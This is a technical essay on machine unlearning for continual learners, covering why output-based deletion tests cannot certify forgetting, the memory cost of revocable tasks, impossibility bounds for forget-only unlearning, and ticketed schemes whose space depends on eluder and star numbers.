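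A deletion test can also use the wrong reference. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted one kind of image from a broader class that stayed in use. Models trained without that kind classified 56.4% of its images correctly, compared with 34.6% for CLPU-DER++ after deletion. Exact unlearning requires a match with the same algorithm run without the deleted data. The reference models seem to come from a different algorithm, since they lost only 1.5 points on old tasks over the run and CLPU-DER++ lost 12.1. The gap of about 22 points therefore may not mean that CLPU-DER++ is inexact. The results also varied widely over the ten runs, with standard deviations of 29 and 27 points. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 12 points.

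More runs and a better reference would fix these problems, but no test of a model's answers can prove that the data are gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows this by construction. It starts with any network that passes the test, such as one retrained without the data. It then adds all the hidden features of the original network to the passing network's last hidden layer and connects them to the output with weights of zero. The new network gives the same answer as the passing one on every input, so it gets the same score, but anyone who reads its hidden layer can recover whatever the original network's features contained.

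The proof explicitly covers scores that measure the distance to a retrained model's outputs, and the JS-ratio and the in-range rate are both of this type. The same problem arises in CLPU-DER++ without any added features. If the robot stopped using the treatment copy but left it on the disk, its answers, and therefore its scores, would be the same as after a real deletion.

The problem also arises in networks that nobody built to show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, to make it forget the digit 3. Nearly all the methods reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. One of these methods deletes the output unit for "3" and leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features, could still recover the digit from the hidden layers as well as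 before.

They suggest comparing hidden layers with those of several retrained models. A probe's score should not drop to zero, because a network that has never seen a 3 still has features that help tell it from an 8. None of the 14 methods matched the retrained models on every probe. Some left too much information about the digit, and others removed more than retraining would have. This test is stricter, but it covers only the probes someone thought to run, so it can't certify a deletion either.

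The output scores can still catch failures. None of DER++'s 25 across-group distances falls within the chance range, so its deletion was almost certainly inexact. CLPU-DER++'s score of 0.96 shows no sign of a leak, but the case for exactness still depends on the argument about how the algorithm computes its weights.

Both scores are also based on an observer who sees only the model after deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted records exactly from small linear classifiers and then tried to identify them. The attack did no better than guessing when it used only the new model. When it used both the old and new models, it ranked a deleted record above another record about 95% of the time for batches of 250 deletions, and almost always for single deletions. An old backup of the robot would likewise expose the treatment, because the technician could see which copy had disappeared.

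### How large is a fixed-size learner?

Liu and colleagues do not report how much memory each learner used or how large the networks were. A plot in their paper places CLPU-DER++ among methods that use extra model space to achieve privacy, but it contains no measurements. Several well-known alternatives also need more memory than one network and a small buffer would take.

Vahedifar and colleagues measured what each learner stores on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks. The last row below was calculated rather than measured, by multiplying the same network size by the peak number of models in Liu and colleagues' request sequence.

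| Learner | Storage (MB) | Networks' worth | What it keeps besides the current weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44.8 | 1 | Nothing |
| LwF | 89.6 | 2 | The previous network |
| EWC | 134.4 | 3 | Old weights and an importance value for each |
| Synaptic Intelligence (SI) | 313.4 | 7 | Old weights and running records of each weight's importance |
| CLPU-DER++ at its peak | 134.4, plus buffers | 3 | Two revocable copies |

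So EWC takes up as much space as CLPU-DER++ with two open tasks, and SI takes up more than twice as much. Neither EWC nor SI can delete a task exactly. But their storage stays the same if the user opens ten more tasks, while CLPU-DER++ would need another 448 MB.

Even that advantage depends on the version of EWC. *Centroids Matching*, a 2022 paper on continual learning, notes that the original saves a snapshot of the model after every task, so its extra memory is the number of tasks times the size of the network, the same growth as storing one copy per revocable task. A later variant, online EWC, uses a network of the same size but keeps a single set of saved values and updates it.

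Implementations also differ in how much they store. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares continual learners on radar signals and counts three stored values per weight for EWC and four for SI, while Vahedifar and colleagues' figure for SI works out to seven. GEM uses the most memory in the radar study. Its network stays the same size, but it stores one gradient for each previous task, and its memory use reaches 182.8 MB after ten tasks. The replay methods need about 35 MB and LwF needs 29.6 MB.

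These figures leave out the memory that a learner uses only during training, which can be far larger. In Vahedifar and colleagues' measurements, LwF used up to 4.8 GB of graphics memory during training, compared with 1.9 GB for the unprotected network, although their storage differs by only 45 MB. For a household robot that trains on its own hardware, peak training memory might be a tighter limit than storage.

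Zhou and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, that comparisons between continual learners should count stored models in the memory budget along with stored examples. The title refers to the number of CIFAR images that take up as much memory as one small network. Each image takes up 3,072 bytes, so 603 of them take up about 1.85 MB, the same as a network with some 460,000 weights. A ResNet-18 takes up as much memory as 14,600 images.

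At that rate, the two extra copies in Liu and colleagues' sequence take as much memory as about 29,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, if they used ResNet-18. At the peak the learner knows four tasks, with 10,000 images each. Storing all of these images with a single network would take about 168 MB, compared with 134 MB for three networks. With a quarter more memory, a learner could keep every training image and retrain exactly after any request, including for tasks that nobody had marked as revocable. Retraining would take more computing time, and the learner would have to keep private data, which may not be acceptable. But on a benchmark with such small images, extra models save little memory compared with keeping the data.

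Replay performs well for the memory it uses. *Layers Matter* (2026) compares ER with EWC on CIFAR-100, using buffers of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images. The largest buffer takes up as much memory as EWC's extra storage on a medium-sized network. On the larger ResNets, replay was more accurate than EWC with every buffer size. EWC adds about 90 MB to a ResNet-18, while 500 images take up 1.5 MB, so replay was more accurate there with roughly a sixtieth of the extra storage. DER++ is also a replay method, which makes it a strong baseline for CLPU-DER++ on memory as well as accuracy. No experiment has given DER++ the same total memory as CLPU-DER++, to use for a bigger network or a much larger buffer. In that comparison, exact deletion would probably reduce accuracy by more than 2.76 points.

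For large pretrained models, the choice is now often between methods that use small adapters instead of full networks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the main network stays frozen. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) trains one adapter per task and merges it into the main network before the next task begins, so storage stays constant. Methods that keep a separate adapter for each task need more storage with every new task, but much less than a full copy would take, and each task stays revocable. Merging the adapters saves the most space but makes every task permanent.

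## Why can a trained model usually not forget exactly without anything else stored?

A single network with merged tasks takes the least space, so it would help if a deletion algorithm could work on the network alone. Suppose the robot's owner never marked the treatment as revocable, but still has recordings of the treatment lessons and hands them over with the request. Radić and colleagues call this forget-only unlearning. Apart from the network itself, the algorithm has nothing to work with except the examples that the user wants deleted. A continual learner is often worse off, because it may have lost those examples too. For several standard learners, Radić and colleagues prove that no forget-only algorithm can delete exactly and still be useful, however much computing time it has.

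### Two datasets behind one model

A simple case is a learner that separates negative from positive points on a line by returning a threshold at the leftmost positive point. Suppose one dataset has a negative point at 3 and positive points at 10, 12 and 40, while another has the same negative point and positive points at 10, 70 and 90. Both give a threshold of 10. If the user deletes the point at 10, retraining gives 12 on the first dataset and 70 on the second.

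The deletion algorithm receives the same input in both cases, the model "10" and the request "delete 10", so it must produce the same output, or the same distribution over outputs if it is randomized. It can return 12, return 70 or choose between them at random, but it will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the datasets.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) had already observed that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same model parameters. Radić and colleagues need a more specific case, in which two datasets that lead to the same model both contain the examples to delete, but retraining without those examples gives different models.

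### From one collision to a general bound

Approximate unlearning has the same problem. Radić and colleagues compare the algorithm's output after a real request with its output when it receives the retrained model and an empty request. This allows the algorithm to add noise even if the learner is deterministic. The utility condition from the first section rules out an algorithm that, for example, always returns 50. If there is nothing to delete, the algorithm must return something near 12 when given the model 12, and something near 70 when given 70. Its single answer to the ambiguous request would have to resemble both of these outputs.

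Now suppose that $N$ datasets give the same model but need $N$ different models after the same deletion. Draw a region around each of these targets, small enough that no two regions overlap. Let $u$ be the largest probability that an empty request moves a target out of its region. If the algorithm satisfies the first section's inequality with $\delta = 0$, its output after the real request must land in each region with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)$. The $N$ probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

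$$\varepsilon \ge \log N + \log(1-u).$$

With 100 colliding datasets and $u = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.55, so some outcomes can be 95 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Exact unlearning requires $\varepsilon = 0$. Even with only two colliding datasets, this is possible only if $u$ is at least one half, which means the algorithm ruins a good model at least half the time when nobody has asked it to delete anything.

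Applying the same argument to the probability of landing outside each region gives $\varepsilon \ge \log\frac{N-1}{N} - \log u$. For two datasets and $u = 0.001$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 6.2. The guarantee therefore gets worse as the algorithm preserves models more faithfully on empty requests. The full theorem uses Rényi divergences, a broader family of distance measures, and also covers datasets whose trained models are only nearly the same in distribution.

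### How far apart the right answers can be

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest points. The hard-margin version allows no training errors and finds the shortest weight vector $w$ such that $y\langle w, x\rangle \ge 1$ for every training point $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$.

Radić and colleagues construct two datasets that share a positive point, which we can place at (0.1, 0). The first also has a positive point at (0.1, 0.1) and a negative one at (−0.1, −0.1). The second has a positive point at (0.1, −0.1) and a negative one at (−0.1, 0.1). The SVM returns $w = (10, 0)$ for both datasets. Trained without the shared point, it returns (5, 5) for the first and (5, −5) for the second, so the two new boundaries are perpendicular.

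The distance between these answers is 10. If all the coordinates are ten times smaller, the distance becomes 100, and shrinking them further can make it arbitrarily large. An algorithm that hides such differences with a fixed amount of random noise therefore can't have one finite $\varepsilon$ that holds for all datasets, even if users delete just one example. The noise would need to be about as large as the weights.

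Collisions also occur for any learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors, provided that each model in its class can be singled out by at most $\tau$ labelled examples. For thresholds on a grid, $\tau$ is 2, because a negative point and the positive point next to it are enough. Suppose the training set contains $\tau + 1$ copies of the examples that single out model A and one copy of those that single out model B. The learner returns A, because A makes at most $\tau$ errors and every other model makes at least $\tau + 1$. If the user deletes all the copies for A, retraining gives B, which could have been any other model in the class. This result is broad, but it requires deleting most of the data. The threshold and SVM examples are more troubling in practice because they need only one deletion.

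### A learner that hides its data in the model

These bounds can't hold for every learner. A threshold learner could return 10.1240 instead of 10, using the later digits to encode the other positive points, 12 and 40. The two datasets would then give different models, and the deletion algorithm could find the right answer from those digits. A network could similarly encode a copy of its training data in its weights.

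A learner can meet the forget-only definition by moving the archive into the model, but this doesn't save space, and anyone who can decode the weights can read the data. Large language models don't have room for a full archive anyway. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. It mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At that rate, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/1,900 of that text. Even if a developer used every bit of its 32 gigabytes of weights, the text would have to be compressed more than 200-fold.

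### How much the model must remember

A learner may not need the whole dataset, since it only has to distinguish cases in which deletion leads to different models. Radić and colleagues measure how much information it needs with the mutual information $I(M;S)$, the number of bits of information that the model $M$ contains about a randomly drawn dataset $S$.

Everything the deletion algorithm knows about the retained data has to come from the model and the request. If its correct answers to several possible requests would together reveal 1,000 bits beyond what the requests themselves reveal, the model must contain at least those 1,000 bits. The user may make only one of the requests, but the model has to be ready for all of them. Since different requests can reveal the same fact, the bound puts them in order and counts only what each answer adds:

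$$I(M;S) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K} H(W_i \mid W_1,\dots,W_{i-1}, U_1,\dots,U_i) - \text{allowance for errors}.$$

Here $U_i$ is the $i$-th of $K$ requests, $W_i$ is the retrained model for that request, and $H$ is the uncertainty about $W_i$ given the earlier answers and the requests so far. Any order of the requests gives a valid bound, so one can choose the order that gives the highest bound.

For the threshold learner, Radić and colleagues divide a line of $N$ positions (here $N$ does not count colliding datasets) into $n$ equal stretches and place one point at random in each. The first $m-1$ points are negative and the rest are positive. The ordinary learner stores only the first positive point, which takes $\log_2(N/n)$ bits. There are $m$ deletion requests. The $i$-th deletes the first $i$ positive points, plus enough negative points to make every request the same size. Each retrained threshold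 then reveals the position of one more positive point, and the earlier answers contain no information about that position. An algorithm that makes no errors therefore needs $m\log_2(N/n)$ bits to support these requests. The construction requires at least $2m$ points.

With 1,000 points, a million positions and up to 100 deletions, the amounts are:

| What the learner can do | Information about the data (bits) |
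|---|---|
| Return the ordinary threshold | 10 |
| Support any deletion of up to 100 points | at least 997 |
| Reproduce the whole dataset | 9,966 |

A threshold on this line has 1,000,001 possible values, so it can hold only about 20 bits. The learner has to store the other 977 bits separately from its usual output. It still needs extra storage if errors are allowed. The minimum is about 979 bits if the algorithm may return the wrong threshold 1% of the time, and about 398 bits if it may be wrong half the time.

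A learner can nearly reach the minimum by keeping the leftmost 101 positive points, because at least one of them survives any 100 deletions. On these datasets that takes about 1,007 bits. But this list only covers 100 deletions over the learner's lifetime. After one deletion, it has 100 points, while a retrained learner would have 101. If the stored list must also match, as Ginart and colleagues' reading of exactness requires, the learner needs every positive point. Otherwise, someone could keep deleting the leftmost point until the learner could no longer determine the threshold.

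In another of their examples, the ordinary model contains no information about the dataset. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. Suppose each category in the data has equally many examples labelled +1 and −1, so every coefficient is zero. Deleting one positive example should make that category's coefficient negative, by an amount that depends on how many examples the category had. With a penalty of 1, the new coefficient should be −1/2 if the category started with one pair of examples, −1/4 if it had two and −1/6 if it had three. The original coefficient is zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. For 1,000 examples arranged this way, error-free deletion needs at least 198 bits. The missing information is only a set of counts, and a learner that keeps such statistics can subtract a deleted example from them.

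The threshold and ridge bounds both depend on how a particular learner chooses its model. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead derives bounds from the class of models the learner can choose from.

### What this means for neural networks

None of these learners is a deep network, and networks may keep much more information about their data than a threshold does. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered a significant fraction of the training images from the weights of some small classifiers. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a deletion algorithm could use such memorised data to give a guarantee. Their results therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who says a large network can forget exactly, though they don't prove that it can't.

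The SVM example is also relevant to some neural networks. Earlier work proved that gradient training pushes linear classifiers and some simple networks towards solutions with a large margin. For a linear classifier, this is the SVM solution. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) builds on these proofs to show that one step of gradient ascent on the deleted point can come close to the result of retraining if the training points are nearly perpendicular to one another.

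In the simplest case, the points are perpendicular and have length 1. The SVM's weight vector is then the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label, so a gradient step of the right size subtracts the deleted point's term. In the colliding datasets above, the points are far from perpendicular. A gradient step on (0.1, 0) can change only the first weight, so it can turn (10, 0) into (5, 0) but not into (5, 5) or (5, −5). A whole task is also likely to contain many similar examples, which are not close to perpendicular. For two-layer networks, the success criterion accepts any network close to an approximate large-margin solution. There can be many of these, so meeting the criterion is weaker than matching a retrained network.

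Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that if a network fits every training example perfectly, the gradient of its loss is zero on both the deleted and the retained examples. An update based on these gradients does not change the network, apart from any noise the algorithm adds. Their method instead requires gradients of the model's outputs on retained data, and a continual learner may no longer have that data.

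Real networks rarely fit their data so perfectly, but gradient ascent is unreliable on them too. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tried to use it to make CIFAR-10 classifiers forget groups of images, and compared the results with retrained models. Most runs either changed the classifier very little or broke it. Some runs on ten random images seemed to work, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, and there is no good way to find these without a retrained model to compare against.

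Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested language models that learn in stages, much as a continual learner does. They trained five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on instructions, invented facts, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would follow the same procedure in all four cases. But when they applied identical gradient-based unlearning to the refusals, the models diverged within a few steps. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the change in accuracy on school mathematics after unlearning differed by up to about 26 percentage points between orders.

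Unlearning was usually slowest right after the refusal training, which is when an owner who wants to delete a lesson as soon as it ends would need it. These experiments show that particular gradient methods fail, but another algorithm might still do better with the same weights. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data or prepare for deletion during training, which are the methods that use extra storage to forget exactly.

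## How many bits must any exact scheme keep?

A continual learner can need a lot of memory even if nobody asks it to forget. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that for some learning problems, memory must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Deletion requires additional memory, and the amount depends on what the learner has to compute and who stores the extra information.

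### Memory without any deletion

In Chen and colleagues' model, each task is a source of examples labelled 0 or 1. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but afterwards it has only what it wrote to memory. At the end it must produce a single function with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. Some rule from a known class fits all the tasks perfectly, but the learner's function may lie outside that class.

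A simplified version of their hard case has $k$ shelves with $d$ rows each, and $kd$ positions in every row. Task 1 marks one position in each row of the first shelf, task 2 does the same on the second shelf, and so on. All of these examples have label 1, so a learner that always outputs 1 makes no mistakes. The last task returns to one of the shelves and gives label 0 to half of the unmarked positions in every row. To tell these positions from the marked ones, the learner must either have stored something about all $kd$ marked positions, since any shelf could be revisited, or store a description of the large set of positions with label 0. Both take on the order of $kd$ bits.

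The full theorem covers examples that take $b$ bits each and classes whose complexity is proportional to $d$. For every choice of $k$, $d$ and $\varepsilon \le 0.01$, and every large enough $b$, there is a class for which a learner with $k+1$ tasks needs at least a constant times

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. Learning one task to within error $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples, so this is about the size of $k$ training sets. On these problems, a learner can hardly do better than to store its data.

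The bound holds only if the learner isn't told which task a question comes from. In the shelf example, a learner that was told could answer 1 for every early task and 0 for the last one, using almost no memory. Liu and colleagues' learner needs to be told the task, so the theorem doesn't show that their learner must store this much. The theorem does explain why a single network of fixed size can't learn an unlimited number of conflicting tasks.

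Going through the tasks several times reduces the memory sharply. With $c$ passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\, d\,b$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the first factor is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. The algorithm builds on boosting, which combines several predictors and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The combined predictor usually lies outside the original class. The large reduction depends on this, because if the final function must belong to the class, $c$ passes can reduce the memory by a factor of only about $c^3$.

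Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot might routinely revisit similar environments, which would give it extra passes. This helps less with a medical treatment that happens once, and a user who has withdrawn a task is unlikely to teach it again.

### Central memory and tickets

Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, study the memory that deletion itself requires. A learning-unlearning scheme consists of two algorithms. Learn takes a dataset $S$ of $n$ labelled examples and returns a predictor from a class $\mathcal{H}$ with as few errors as possible, along with some auxiliary information, $\text{aux}$. Unlearn later receives the examples to delete, $S_I$, and must return the same predictor that Learn would have returned without them:

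$$\text{Unlearn}(S_I, \text{aux}) = \text{Learn}(S \setminus S_I).$$

In the central model, the learner stores $\text{aux}$ itself, and the memory it uses is the length of $\text{aux}$ in bits. Forget-only unlearning, from the previous section, is the case where $\text{aux}$ contains only the trained model.

In the ticketed model, Learn also produces a ticket for each example and gives it to the example's contributor. Anyone who wants to delete an example has to hand in its ticket. Unlearn can use these tickets together with $\text{aux}$, but it has no access to the tickets of people who stay.

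Ghazi and colleagues call a scheme space-efficient if the sizes of $\text{aux}$ and each ticket are polynomial in the logarithms of the number of examples in the dataset, the number of possible examples and the number of possible predictors. Storing the whole dataset always allows exact forgetting but isn't space-efficient in this sense. They also assume that some predictor in the class fits the original data perfectly, which makes a large difference to the results below.

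### A ticket scheme with eight examples

The main ticket scheme works for classes in which the learner can summarise groups of examples separately and then combine the summaries. A class is $C$-bit mergeable if three procedures exist for it. Encode turns any group of examples into $C$ bits that don't depend on the order of the examples. Merge takes the encodings of two groups and computes the encoding of the combined group. Decode turns an encoding into a predictor that fits the examples.

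For thresholds on a line, Encode can record the smallest positive point. Merge keeps the smaller of two such points, and Decode places the threshold just below the recorded point. Storing the point takes about 20 bits for a line with a million positions.

Suppose eight people contribute positive points at 41, 12, 77, 30, 10, 58, 25 and 63, in that order. The learner places the examples at the bottom of a binary tree. It joins neighbours into the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}, joins the pairs into two groups of four, and joins those at the top. It encodes every group below the top. Each person's ticket contains the encodings of the groups that branch off on the way from the top to that person's example:

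| Ticket | Neighbour | Neighbouring pair | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2 | {1}: 41 | {3,4}: 30 | {5,6,7,8}: 10 |
| Person 5 | {6}: 58 | {7,8}: 25 | {1,2,3,4}: 12 |

If person 5 leaves, the three groups on the ticket cover everyone else. Merging them takes the smallest of 58, 25 and 12, so the new smallest positive point is 12, the same as after retraining.

If persons 2 and 5 leave together, the learner cannot use the "other half" entries, because each covers someone who is leaving. The remaining entries cover {1}, {3,4}, {6} and {7,8}, which are the six people who stay. The smallest of 41, 30, 58 and 25 is 25, which is again correct. In general, the learner uses the largest groups in the tree that contain nobody who is leaving, and the tickets it receives always include those groups' encodings.

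The layout resembles a Merkle tree, a cryptographic structure that lets someone verify one item using only the hashes along its path. A ticket contains one encoding for each level of the tree plus the example's number, so it takes $O(C \log n)$ bits. The learner stores only the current predictor.

For a million examples on a line with a million positions, a ticket has 20 encodings of 20 bits and takes about 53 bytes, including its number. All the tickets together take about 53 megabytes, while the raw data would take 2.6 megabytes. Tickets therefore increase the total storage but spread it over so many people that nobody has to keep much. If the household robot has a single owner who taught it everything, the tickets just move the storage from the robot to the owner's laptop.

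A person who loses their ticket may be unable to delete their example, and an unprotected ticket reveals other people's data. Person 5 could read from the table that person 6 contributed 58. Ghazi and colleagues mention encrypting the tickets, which would prevent this leak.

Several other classes are mergeable. Products of $d$ thresholds label a point positive only if it exceeds a separate threshold in each of $d$ coordinates. They need $O(d \log |\mathcal{X}|)$ bits, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible points. Parity functions, which check whether the sum of certain input bits is odd, need $O(d^2)$ bits for inputs of length $d$. Each example is a linear equation in the unknown choice of bits, and a learner can reduce any number of consistent equations to at most $d$.

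### Thresholds are cheap and point functions are not

Ghazi and colleagues also prove that thresholds have a space-efficient scheme in the central model, without tickets. The threshold learner in the previous section needed at least 997 bits to support up to 100 deletions because it always had to return the leftmost positive point. A scheme that can choose any threshold that fits the data can use fewer bits, for example by using binary search.

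The learner first tries the middle threshold. If a negative example lies above it, the learner moves to the middle of the upper half, and if a positive example lies below it, the learner moves to the middle of the lower half. It stops at the first threshold that fits all the examples. On a line with a million positions, this takes at most 20 attempts. For each threshold it tries, the learner stores the number of examples that the threshold misclassifies.

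When users delete examples, the learner subtracts the errors on those examples from these counts and returns the first threshold whose count is zero. Retraining would check the thresholds in the same order and stop at the same one. With 1,000 examples, the 20 counts take 10 bits each, or 200 bits in total, and they support any deletion.

A point function labels one position positive and all others negative. Naming one of a million positions takes only 20 bits, but Ghazi and colleagues prove that any central scheme for point functions needs memory proportional to the number of positions.

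Suppose a learner returns the smallest position not ruled out by a negative example, and every position except the last has either one or two negative examples. The learner therefore returns the last position. If a user deletes a negative example at position 500, the learner must switch to position 500 if that was the only example there, and otherwise stay at the last position. The deletion could be at any position except the last, so the learner has to store whether each of them had one example or two. For a million positions, that takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

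Tickets avoid this problem because each one can record how many examples share its position. The tree doesn't help with point functions, which aren't efficiently mergeable, but Ghazi and colleagues give a separate ticket scheme for them. It solves what they call the count-to-zero problem, in which the learner only needs to find out whether a request withdraws every example in a group. Ticket size grows extremely slowly, like the logarithm of the inverse Ackermann function of the number of examples, $n$. Ghazi and colleagues also prove that for any non-trivial class, the memory in a ticketed scheme must increase with $n$.

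### Measuring the complexity of a class

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues look for a property of a class that determines how much memory deletion needs. Their learner has a task called realizability testing, which is to say whether any predictor in the class fits the retained data perfectly. The answer is only yes or no, but the original data may contain contradictions. They use four measures of a class:

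- The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold labels a left-hand point positive and a right-hand point negative.
- The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of labelled points in which the earlier labels never settle the next one. For thresholds on $N$ positions it is $N$. If we learn from left to right that positions 1, 2 and 3 are negative, position 4 could still have either label.
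- The star number is the size of the largest set of labelled points that fits the class and still fits it after we flip any single label. For thresholds it is 2, from a negative point and a positive point to its right.
- The hollow star number is the size of the largest set of labelled points that doesn't fit the class but would fit it after we flip any single label. For thresholds it is also 2, from a positive point and a negative point to its right.

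| Class | VC dimension | Eluder dimension | Star number | Hollow star number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on $N$ positions | 1 | $N$ | 2 | 2 |
| Point functions on $N$ positions | 1 | $N-1$ | $N-1$ | $N$ |
| Halfspaces in $d \ge 2$ dimensions | $d+1$ | infinite | infinite | at most $d+2$ |

A halfspace labels points positive on one side of a flat boundary and negative on the other. In the plane, the four corners of a square form a hollow star if neighbouring corners have different labels. No straight line separates the positive corners from the negative ones, but one does if we flip the label of any single corner.

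The eluder dimension and the star number differ only in whether order matters. As *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) explains, each point must be undetermined given the points before it in an eluder sequence, or given all the other points in a star. The star number is therefore never larger than the eluder dimension, and it can be arbitrarily smaller, as it is for thresholds. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the star number roughly as the number of "singletons" that fit inside a class, meaning functions that each differ from a common base function at exactly one of the chosen points. Point functions are the simplest example.

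### A small VC dimension doesn't keep deletion cheap

In ordinary learning, the VC dimension determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. Classes with a small VC dimension also have sample compression schemes, which select a few training examples from which the learner can recover the labels of the rest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove, by constructing an example, that a class with a small VC dimension can still need nearly as much memory as the full dataset to handle later deletions, so keeping only those few examples isn't enough in general.

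One version of the construction has 1,000 "code" examples, all labelled negative. These form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has its own secret point, which may or may not be in the dataset as another negative example. The class has one predictor per pair, which labels the pair and its secret point positive and everything else negative.

At first, no predictor fits, because each one gets two code examples wrong. If a user deletes one pair of code examples, only that pair's predictor can fit, and it fits only if the pair's secret point isn't in the dataset. Whether a predictor fits after the deletion therefore reveals whether the secret point was there. The user could choose any pair, so the learner has to store 499,500 bits even if it only needs to support a single request to delete two examples.

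Each predictor labels only three points positive, so the VC dimension is at most 3. The Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time, is also at most 3. This class is therefore easy to learn, but supporting deletion still takes about one bit of memory per example.

Tickets help only partly here. Every request consists of code examples, so the tickets of those 1,000 examples and the central memory must together contain all 499,500 bits. At least one ticket or the central memory must therefore take up about 500 bits. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use groups larger than pairs to push the required ticket size close to the size of the whole dataset, while the Littlestone dimension stays constant.

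### The eluder bound and the two results for thresholds

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for every class, a central scheme for realizability testing needs memory at least proportional to the smaller of $n$ and the eluder dimension. Thresholds on $N$ positions have eluder dimension $N$, so testing them takes linear memory. Yet the binary search above uses only 200 bits to find a threshold that fits.

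The two results make different assumptions about the data. Ghazi and colleagues assume that the original data fit some threshold. Such data still fit after any deletion, so a realizability test could always return yes and would need no memory. The eluder bound uses datasets with contradictory labels, where the test's result depends on exactly which contradictions the user removes.

Take a line with four positions and put a positive example at each of them. Then add negative examples at some of the positions, say 1, 3 and 4. These negative examples are the secret that the learner must remember, and deletion requests can reveal it from right to left:

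1. Delete the positive examples at 1, 2 and 3. The only positive example left is at 4, and the test says no because there is also a negative example at 4.
2. Delete the positive examples at 1, 2 and 4 and the negative one at 4. The test says no again, so there is a negative example at 3.
3. Delete the positive examples at 1, 3 and 4 and the negative ones at 3 and 4. This leaves a negative example at 1 and a positive one at 2. A threshold fits between them, so the test says yes and there is no negative example at 2.
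4. Delete everything at positions 2, 3 and 4. The test says no, because position 1 still has both labels.

The requests are alternatives, and each starts from the original memory. Together, the four answers give four independent bits, so the memory must have contained them. The same argument works for any eluder sequence, because the labels on the earlier points never determine the label on the next one.

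Binary search fails on such data because negative examples may lie above the middle threshold while positive ones lie below it. The half the learner should search then depends on what the user deletes. The learner would need error counts in both halves, and in both halves of those, until it had a count for nearly every threshold.

Real datasets usually contain some contradictory labels, so the linear bound may be closer to practice than the 200 bits. But few applications need to know whether a perfect predictor exists. The main theorems of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues are about this yes-or-no test, though they report that their techniques also give bounds for finding the predictor with the fewest errors.

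Allowing approximate unlearning barely lowers the eluder bound. The correct answer is always a definite yes or no, so the wrong answer has probability zero. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the definition multiplies that zero, so only $\delta$ can reduce the memory needed. With $\delta = 0.01$, the learner still has to store about 92% of the bits.

How much memory is needed beyond the eluder bound is an open question. A learner can always store the number of errors for each predictor in the class, which takes about $|\mathcal{H}| \log n$ bits. A class with eluder dimension $e$ has at most $2^e$ predictors, so about $2^e \log n$ bits are enough, while order $e$ bits are necessary when the dataset is large. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ask whether memory polynomial in $e$ and the usual logarithms is enough. A result cited in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) limits the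 number of predictors to $2^{sL}$, where $s$ is the star number and $L$ is the Littlestone dimension, so a class can't be large if both are small.

### What tickets save

With tickets, the star number can replace the eluder dimension. If a predictor in the class fits the data, the learner goes through the examples and drops each one that doesn't narrow the set of predictors that fit. The remaining examples form a star, so there are at most $s$ of them. For thresholds, they are the rightmost negative point and the leftmost positive point. If no predictor fits, a short encoding can record that instead.

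These encodings are mergeable, because a predictor fits two groups together exactly when it fits each of them. So the tree from the eight-person example also works here, and each ticket takes $O(s \log |\mathcal{Z}| \log n)$ bits, where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of possible labelled examples. The learner stores a single bit, the current answer.

For a million examples on a line with a million positions, a ticket for thresholds takes about 860 bits, while a central scheme needs at least 500,000 bits. This shows that tickets do more than divide up a central scheme's memory, because the person who asks for a deletion brings exactly the information it requires.

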